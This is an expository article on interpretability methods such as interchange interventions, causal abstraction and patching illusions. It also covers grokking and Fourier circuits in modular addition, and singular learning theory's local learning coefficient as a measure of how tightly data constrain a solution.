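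$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's output after swap } k = \text{algorithm's output after swap } k\,\big].$$

If 188 swaps out of 200 match, IIA is 94%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many swaps would match even if the swapped place had no role in the computation. For example, with (4, 1, 7) as the source, $a+b$ is again 5 and the predicted output is still 9, so swapping a place with no role would also produce a match. In a yes-or-no task, guessing matches about half the time.

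*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds a requirement from the philosophy of representation, that a state which represents something should also be able to misrepresent it. Suppose the adding network answers 10 for (2, 3, 4). If the place for $a+b$ holds 6 on that run, the network misrepresented that sum and then added 4 correctly. If the place holds 5, the mistake happened elsewhere. Natural errors can therefore test a claim about a representation without any intervention.

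### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules that compute each one from others. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm. In the general form that Geiger and colleagues give, the algorithm abstracts the network if there is a map $\tau$ from network states to algorithm states, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

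$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In the example, the left side means patching the network, running it and reading off its answer. The right side means setting $a+b$ to 7 in the algorithm and computing $7+4$. The two have to agree, and IIA measures how often they do in a sample of swaps.

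In the simplest case each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. Trained networks seldom have such a tidy layout. Suppose that the adding network stores $s=a+b$ and $c$ in two neurons, with

$$n_1 = s+2c, \qquad n_2 = 2s-c.$$

The two neurons have values (13, 6) in the base run and (21, 7) in the source run. Copying only the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run gives an answer of 13.8, and copying only the second gives 9.2. Neither is 11, the answer expected from changing $s$ alone, even though the two neurons together encode $s$. The experimenter can get 11 by rotating the axes so that one of them measures $s$, copying that coordinate and rotating back, which sets the neurons to (15, 10).

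This change of axes is an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that expresses the activations in new coordinates before the swap. Researchers usually have to learn $\phi$. The standard method, distributed alignment search, fixes the number of coordinates to swap and applies $\phi$ to the activations of both runs. It then copies those coordinates from the source run to the base run, applies $\phi^{-1}$ and lets the base run finish. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The IIA is the proportion that match on held-out pairs.

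Geiger and colleagues describe a success of this method. In their task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Earlier work by Geiger and others failed to find groups of neurons in a trained network that held these two results, but rotating one layer's activations revealed where the results were represented.

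### Backup components and illusions

An ablation can miss a component that matters. Suppose one attention head supplies the answer and another supplies it only when the first head's contribution is missing. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who ablates one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has a role. Removing both would show that they do. As Sutter and colleagues note in *Parasite Features*, earlier studies found that language models can compensate for ablated components, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a component is unused.

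Patching along a direction can mislead in the opposite way, by creating an effect that the network's normal computation lacks. For the language model with the added gender neuron, we can plot gender on the first axis and grammatical number on the second. The model writes a singular verb when the number coordinate is below 0 and a plural verb when it is above 0. Suppose "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5), with the same number coordinate because both are singular. Copying the gender coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, −0.5), and the verb correctly stays singular.

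We can now copy along the diagonal halfway between the axes. The two points differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patched point is therefore (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are" instead of "is". Because the patch turns a difference in gender into a movement along the number axis, gender seems to control the number of the verb, although nothing in the model connects them.

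*Parasite Features* recounts an illusion of this kind that Makelov and colleagues described. Their version involves two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary across ordinary inputs but changes the output when a patch activates it. Wu and colleagues replied that a patch isn't necessarily an illusion just because it uses directions with no downstream effect, since a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions.

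Sutter and colleagues avoid that dispute by using a direction that is active in normal operation and linking it to an unrelated variable. They trained alignment maps that made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural in Pythia-1B, a small language model. Hardly anyone would believe that result, but their other case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. In two-digit addition, 27 + 64 needs a carried one and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced strong intervention results.

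Closer inspection suggested that the map had not found the carry. Sutter and colleagues moved inputs around the two-dimensional plane the map had picked out and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but answers shifted by 10 along the perpendicular one. Ordinary problems all lay in a region in between, where the answer didn't change. By contrast, when the team repeated this for real subject-verb agreement, ordinary sentences lay inside the region for the verb form the model gave them. The carry signal could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, whereas a real carry variable would be expected to shift them only by 10.

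Deleting the suspicious plane lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The plane therefore contributes little, unless backup components compensate for its removal. Llama may still have a carry variable that linear maps can't detect.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Nonlinear alignment maps cause a more general problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, if alignment maps can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and every output must be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's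 variables in the right order.

In outline, if the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can determine which two inputs took part in a swap. If every output is reachable, the map can send the result to an activation vector that produces the algorithm's answer. The map itself then implements the algorithm, like a lookup table placed between two layers.

The experiments also cover networks that can't do the task, which the theorem does not. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With flexible maps, randomly initialised Pythia models reached an IIA of 100%, although they could not complete the sentences. On the task with two pairs of objects, a small random network reached over 80%. So a perfect score from such a map is not evidence that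 training produced the algorithm.

In practice, even the flexible maps stayed near 50% on one algorithm, which stored a copy of the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small, because the network did seem to contain the information. The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to rotations. Geiger and colleagues see some justification for this because information that a linear map can read is plausibly easy for later layers to read. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps improved over training roughly as the model improved, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. But restricting the maps assumes something about how networks store information, and some variables may need a more flexible map. Researchers have disagreed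 about how information is stored even in networks trained on the board game Othello. Linear maps can also give misleading results, as the false carry variable shows.

Researchers can also reply by testing the map on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible maps for the name task did badly. They had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. A held-out set of new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this, so it matters what researchers hold out. For the adding network, they might learn the map on numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones.

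Geiger and colleagues base their philosophical reply on this point. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can match to it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had drawn similar conclusions about physical objects and computer programs decades earlier. But most matches explain little, because a good explanation should help predict what the network will do on inputs outside the original experiment, and a map that works like a lookup table can't do that. This reply concedes a good deal to the critics, since high IIA on familiar inputs is no longer enough to establish which algorithm explains the behaviour. But it also lets researchers choose between two maps that score equally well by testing how well each predicts the network's outputs on new inputs.

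The easiest safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same design, much as Hewitt and Liang did with their probes. If the search scores 95% on the trained network and 50% on the untrained one, training has produced something that the map can find. If it scores 95% on both, the map can reach that score without the network being trained, so the score isn't evidence of what training produced. A gap between the scores doesn't prove that the network uses the proposed algorithm, because a trained network also has more directions in which the search can find a false match.

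The kinds of evidence therefore work best in combination, each with its own control.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the variable | The activations carry information about the variable | Whether the probe did the work, and whether the network uses the information | Random labels, an untrained network and a simple probe |
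| A frozen probe works in another format or language | The same direction tracks the variable in both | Whether it tracks something that merely accompanies the variable | Inputs that separate the two, and a new probe trained on the second format |
| Ablation harms performance | The output depends on the component | What the component computes, and whether an unfamiliar value did the damage | Several replacement values, and random components of equal size |
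| Ablation has no effect | The network can do without the component on these inputs | Whether a backup took over | Joint ablation of possible backups |
| Patching changes the output | The patched activations carry information that can change the answer | Which variable carries it, and whether the patch created an unnatural route | Inputs that differ in one variable, and separate patches along each part of a direction |
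| Steering changes the output | The direction can control the output | Whether the network normally uses it | Ordinary strengths, random directions and an ablation of the direction |
| Interchange interventions match an algorithm | Some map makes the network behave like the algorithm under the tested swaps | Whether the map did the work, and whether other algorithms match too | Restricted maps, new kinds of input, an untrained network and rival algorithms |

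## How does a network move from memorising examples to computing a rule?

A claim about a network's algorithm is easiest to judge when researchers understand the whole network, and they have come closest to that with networks trained on modular addition. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A small network trained on part of the addition table first memorises that part. Much later in training, with no change in the data, it starts to get the missing entries right.

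Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on equations of the form $a \circ b = c$, where every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved for about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level.

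The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks were trained on 25–30% of the table for combining permutations of five objects, cutting the data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

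The test set for addition also includes reversed training pairs, such as 9 + 5 when the network was trained on 5 + 9, and these have the same answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that networks which had only memorised their training pairs also got the reversed pairs right, but failed on pairs that were new in both orders.

### Adding numbers on a circle

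Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The finished network works as follows:

1. It places each number on a few circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
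2. It adds the two angles by multiplying these coordinates. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the angles, the standard trigonometric identities give the coordinates of their sum, $w_k(a+b)$:
$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over its circles. Each cosine peaks when $c$ is the correct sum. Full turns don't change a cosine, so the network never has to subtract 113.

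We can follow these steps for 5 + 9 modulo 12. On the circle with $k=1$, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The coordinates are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), and the identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87. That is the point at 60°, where 2 sits. The scores from three circles, with equal weights, are:

| Possible answer | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | Total |
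|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The first circle alone would pick the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.13. Modulo 113, a single circle would score the right answer at 1 and the best wrong answers at 0.998. The network needs several circles because each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so these errors cancel out.

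### The evidence for the algorithm

The first clue to the network's method was that the vectors it had learned for its 113 numbers were periodic. Nanda and colleagues analysed them with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

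They then checked the individual steps of the computation. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each of the five frequencies. If the description is right, projecting the activations onto these directions should give $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. These functions accounted for 93–98% of the variation in these projections.

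The team used ablation to test whether the network depended on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing (4.73).

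This is stronger evidence than a high score from a flexible alignment map, because the formula came from the weights and left little for a map to learn. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines also improved its test loss. However, the result is for a particular kind of network on a task with only 12,769 inputs.

### What changes before test accuracy does

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to saved copies of the network and look for it at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily while test accuracy stays flat:

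- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are left in the output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circuit formed. Test loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while the network removed its memorised solution.

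Gradual changes in a network can produce a sudden jump in its accuracy on unseen pairs. Suppose that on one such pair the memorising part adds 10 points to a wrong answer and the circuit adds 4 to the right one. If these change to 7 and 6, the network is still wrong, but at 5 and 8 it is right. On training pairs both parts favour the correct answer, so training accuracy stays at 100%.

Researchers can compute these measures only after they know the final five frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. More general measures, such as the local learning coefficient, can be used without decoding the circuit first.

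### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

If the training data are already fitted, it is not obvious why anything should change. Most explanations start from weight decay, a standard training method that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero. It adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm, the overall size of the parameters. The penalty still favours some solutions when several fit the data equally well.

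*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can then lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. In a simulation with two lookup tables standing in for the circuits, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both tables were learned equally fast. When the generalising table was less efficient, the simulation never generalised.

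The account also makes a new prediction, that memorising should be more efficient than generalising below a critical dataset size, because each extra training example gives the memorising circuit more to store but not the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and training them further on only a small part of the same addition table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold did not change when they varied the strength of weight decay.

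They also trained 200 new networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size. After fitting the training data, at least six got stuck at middling test accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it, so it supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. I find ungrokking hard to explain if the network simply discovers the rule, because the network had already learned the rule and further training removed it.

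The main gap in this explanation is that weight decay can't fully account for the change, since Power and colleagues' network generalised without it in their million-step experiment. Varma and colleagues suspect that something else about gradient descent has a similar effect, but they don't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

### The path and the length of the delay

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) asks which path a network takes after memorising. His simplest example is a model with two parameters, $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The parameters that fit this example perfectly form the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2), where the model would answer 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then slowly moves the parameters along the line to about (1, 1), the point on it nearest to zero,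 where the model can add any two numbers.

Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly under certain conditions. Near the set of parameters with zero loss, the gradient of the loss points almost straight towards the set, so only weight decay moves the network along it, in whichever direction shrinks the parameter norm fastest. The proof assumes squared-error loss, more parameters than are needed to memorise the data, smooth activation functions, infinitely small training steps and vanishingly weak weight decay. It doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss that Nanda and Varma used, which never reaches exactly zero.

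He then simulated a two-layer network learning addition modulo 37, solving for the second layer at every step so that training loss was always zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, by which time the network represented the numbers as points on circles. Delayed generalisation can therefore happen without further improvement on the training data.

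But minimising the norm helps only when the network can compute the intended rule with small weights. If the intended rule in Musat's example had been "double the first number", the training example would still have been consistent with it, and weight decay would still have led to addition.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to predict how long the delay lasts. Weight decay with strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the parameters by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so the time needed to get from one norm to another grows with the logarithm of their ratio:

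$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage, the two norms are those of the memorising and generalising solutions, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". With $\gamma = 0.001$ and a ratio of 20, the delay is on the order of 3,000 steps. Across 293 training runs, the delay was inversely related to weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$) and to learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$). Predictions made at the moment of memorisation, using a method based on the formula, had an average error of 35%.

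The derivation treats the network as approximately linear near its memorised solution. Formally, this requires a width far above 2,000. The networks had a width of 128, but Truong and colleagues argue from the good fit that the approximation holds anyway. I also see a tension between the formula and the results on dataset size. Near Varma's critical size, the two solutions should have similar norms, so the formula suggests a short delay unless the norm shrinks much more slowly there. In practice, the delay becomes extremely long as the dataset gets smaller.

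### Why these frequencies?

None of this explains why Nanda's network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. He and colleagues trace the choice to the random starting weights. In their two-layer networks, each neuron begins with a mixture of all frequencies and ends with one. For a given neuron and frequency, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the strengths of that wave in its input and output weights, and let $D$ measure how far the two waves are out of step. Early in training, with modulus $p$,

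$$\dot\alpha \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \dot\beta \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

while $D$ moves towards zero. A dot means the rate of change. Strong waves that are in step grow fastest, and growing makes them grow faster still.

If two waves are both in step and start at strengths 1 and 1.1, with each growing at a rate equal to the square of its strength, they reach strengths of 10 and 110 by time 0.9. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which every frequency is assigned a ticket at initialisation. Such a lottery would explain why networks trained from different random seeds settle on different frequencies while computing the same sums.

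The proof assumes small starting weights, a squared activation function and training on the entire table, so it is not a theory of grokking itself. The grokking experiment used weight decay and trained the network on only 75% of the table. The frequencies competed while the network was memorising, and weight decay then removed the weaker ones as test loss fell sharply.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and they derive the waves from the training data instead. For a fixed $a$, increasing $b$ by one always increases the answer by one, so the rows of the table are shifted copies of one another. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every shift, changing only in phase. In their theory, which also assumes small starting weights, weight decay sets a threshold that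 a neuron's strongest wave must outgrow to survive.

They also gave 10% of the training examples random labels. With no weight decay, the network fitted all the training examples but got no test pairs right. With a little weight decay, it scored almost 100% on the correctly labelled examples, the mislabelled ones and the test pairs, so it had memorised the exceptions and learned the rule at the same time. With five times as much weight decay, it kept the rule but forgot the wrong labels. Networks therefore don't have to memorise examples and compute a rule in separate, successive stages.

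### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

Two networks can reach 100% accuracy on modular addition by different methods. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that different architectures learn different solutions, known as the "clock" and the "pizza" (recounted in Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*). The clock, described above, multiplies coordinates to add angles. The pizza first averages the two points on the circle. Their average lies on the line through the centre that bisects the angle between them, and that line is enough to identify the sum.

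Averaging has a side effect that multiplication lacks. Since

$$\cos(wa) + \cos(wb) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big),$$

the strength of the signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour circle, 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre and says nothing about their sum. Other circles have to fill the gap. A clock network should be equally confident about all pairs, whereas a pizza network should be less confident about some, so the scores can tell the two apart when accuracy can't.

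He and colleagues studied networks that also add the two inputs before any nonlinear step, and found the same dependence on $a-b$ in the neurons. For an idealised version with a squared activation function, they prove that some errors never cancel. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer, 14, gets the highest peak, but 10 and 18 (twice 5 and twice 9) get peaks half as high. These smaller peaks reveal how the network works, even though it always chooses the correct answer.

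The same problem arises for groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Varma and colleagues report that Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the trigonometric account from modular addition to arbitrary groups. The natural extension replaces rotations of a circle with larger matrices, one for each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle.

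A rival account uses cosets, which divide a group into equal-sized classes. For example, one can compute 5 + 9 modulo 12 from remainders. Divided by 3, the numbers leave 2 and 0, so the answer leaves 2. Divided by 4, they each leave 1, so the answer again leaves 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that fits both is 2. Shuffles allow a similar method. Power and colleagues had already noticed a possible sign of it in a network trained on the 120 shuffles, where the output weights formed clusters, each of them a coset.

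Researchers have disagreed about which account describes trained networks, partly because the two accounts overlap mathematically. On the 12-hour clock, the wave with frequency 4 repeats every three hours, so a neuron that follows it also tracks the remainder modulo 3. More generally, any quantity that depends only on a shuffle's coset can be written as a sum of entries from the matrices, so a neuron's correlation with the matrices is compatible with both accounts. A better test is whether the neuron responds identically to all shuffles in the same coset, and whether swapping its activations between two of them leaves the output unchanged. Modular addition with a prime modulus avoids this ambiguity, because a prime has no divisors between 1 and itself whose remainders a neuron could track.

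### Beyond small tables

Kim and colleagues studied the task in a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from a random one. They represented the numbers 0 to 22 by handwritten letters from A to W, showed the model two letters and trained it to draw the letter for their sum. They put both orders of each pair in the same set, either training or test. When each letter had one fixed image, the model memorised first and generalised much later. It relied on four frequencies. Its attention layer supplied the sines and cosines, and the next layer combined them into products.

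With 256 images per letter, the model determined the sum early in denoising and the details of the handwriting later. When the experimenters started denoising partway through, from a noised image of the wrong letter, the model could correct the letter only if enough noise remained. A measure of the concentration of the model's internal frequencies predicted this cut-off well across experiments ($R^2 = 0.84$). The circle method therefore doesn't depend on symbols as inputs or scores as outputs. The task is still modular addition, though, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism extends to other tasks.

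The delay occurs in more settings than the circles do. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to Varma and colleagues, Liu's team induced it on ordinary data by starting with very large parameters. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which has no competing circuits. So a delayed jump does not by itself show that a network has built an algorithm.

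There is less evidence from language-model pretraining. Olsson and colleagues (2022) linked an abrupt change early in training to the formation of induction heads, the circuits that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Varma and colleagues discuss a study by Singh and colleagues in which models later stopped using the context this way and relied on information stored in their parameters instead, unless training included weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the difference, but they did not test this.

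An abrupt gain also doesn't count as grokking unless the network fitted its training data long before. Modular addition shows a clean jump because there is nothing useful to learn between memorising the table and computing the sum. Language modelling requires spelling, grammar, facts and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect the circuits for these to differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form. Many small transitions at different times could add up to a smooth overall loss curve, which would give little sign of when a particular rule had replaced memorised examples.

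## Why does training pick one solution among many that fit?

In networks trained on modular addition, weight decay helps explain why a rule replaces memorised answers. Networks trained on messier data can also fit it in many ways, but they often generalise well without weight decay. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that weight decay leaves much of this generalisation unexplained.

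"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving each training image a random label, so that the networks could fit the labels only by memorising them. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images but 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same training settings, it again reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on the test images. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories.

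Classical learning theory explains good generalisation by limits on what a family of models can fit. If a family can fit only a few of the possible labellings of 50,000 images, a member that fits the true labels is unlikely to have done so by luck. Inception can apparently fit any labelling, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. Weight decay doesn't explain its generalisation either, because it only raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. Adding randomly cropped copies of the images helped more (89.31%), but the network generalised well without them.

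The experiment also suggests that some solutions fit the training data but generalise badly. A network that can fit random labels could presumably fit the true training labels together with a wrong label for every test image, giving it perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy. Training on the true labels doesn't produce such a network, so something must favour other solutions.

### Simplicity bias

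A popular answer is that training tends to find simple functions. A similar result has been proved for linear models with more parameters than examples, where gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. For neural networks, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) attributes this tendency mainly to how parameters map to functions. A few functions, mostly simple ones, account for a large share of the parameter settings that fit the data, so even choosing among those settings at random would usually give a simple function.

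But what counts as simple depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain multi-layer perceptron with about 1.74 million parameters, slightly more than Inception had. It fitted the true labels perfectly too, but scored only 52.39% on the test images. If both networks found the simplest function that fitted, then "simplest" must mean something different for each network. In the bracket experiments by Li and colleagues, the proportion of networks that learned Nested rather than Equal-count varied with regularisation and initialisation as well as architecture.

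Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, take the objection further. A classical theorem links the simplicity of a whole family of models to generalisation. They know of no such theorem for the simplicity of a single model, and they doubt that a robust one is possible, because a model that is short to describe in one encoding can be long in another. Counting parameters has the same problem. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one parameter but can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. On their view, saying that a network generalises because it found a simple function assumes the link between simplicity and generalisation that needs explaining.

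A better measure of simplicity would not depend on how the network is parameterised, and would have a proven link to generalisation. Mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers such a measure, although the proof applies to Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

### Measuring how tightly the data constrain a solution

Take a solution $w^*$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. This volume shrinks as the tolerance does. In the simplest case it shrinks as a power of $\varepsilon$,

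$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = -\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)},$$

and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Each halving of the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify a setting that is good enough. A low LLC means that many nearby settings do almost as well.

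Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$, the settings with low loss form a disc. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, they form a strip along the line $u+v=0$, because a change in $u$ can cancel a change in $v$.

| Tolerance | Area where $u^2+v^2<\varepsilon$ | Area where $(u+v)^2<\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.0399 |

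Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the disc 100 times smaller but the strip only about 10 times smaller, so the disc has $\lambda = 1$ and the strip has $\lambda = 1/2$. Both models have two parameters, but in the strip's model the data constrain only the sum of the two parameters.

In these examples, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2 to the LLC, each in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and each in which it stays constant contributes 0. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, the LLC is $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks can have a much lower LLC because many changes to their parameters cancel out or have no effect, and statisticians call such models singular.

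Musat's two-parameter example has the same geometry, because its squared error, $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, becomes $(u+v)^2$ if we set $u=w_1-1$ and $v=w_2-1$. Every solution on the line $w_1+w_2=2$ has an LLC of 1/2, whether or not it adds other numbers correctly, so we can't use the LLC to tell them apart. The LLC is useful only for comparing solutions that the data constrain to different degrees.

The LLC avoids part of Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) point out in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, whereas such a change can make a valley in the loss look arbitrarily steep or flat. The LLC still depends on the architecture and the data.

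### From volume to odds

Bayesian learning starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a distribution over parameter settings, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. With $n$ training examples and an average loss of $L_n(w)$, the resulting posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. The free energy of a region $U$ around a solution is minus the logarithm of the total weight there:

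$$F_n(U) = -\log\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n.$$

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. The first term comes from the factor $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$, which applies to the whole region. The second comes from the volume of settings near $w^*$ that keep a meaningful share of the posterior weight. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the loss at $w^*$ get almost no weight, and the rest have a volume of roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of that volume is $\lambda\log n$. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior.

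Suppose solutions A and B fit the data equally well, but B's LLC is higher by 2. With 1,000,000 examples, the log odds in favour of A are

$$2\log(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 27.6,$$

so the posterior favours A by about a trillion to one, apart from the terms left out. B can still win if it fits better. If its loss is lower by 0.001 per example, then it has the lower free energy once $0.001\,n > 2\log n$, which happens at about 20,000 examples. The posterior prefers the simpler solution below that number and the more accurate one above it. Because the odds change exponentially with the difference in free energy, the switch can be abrupt.

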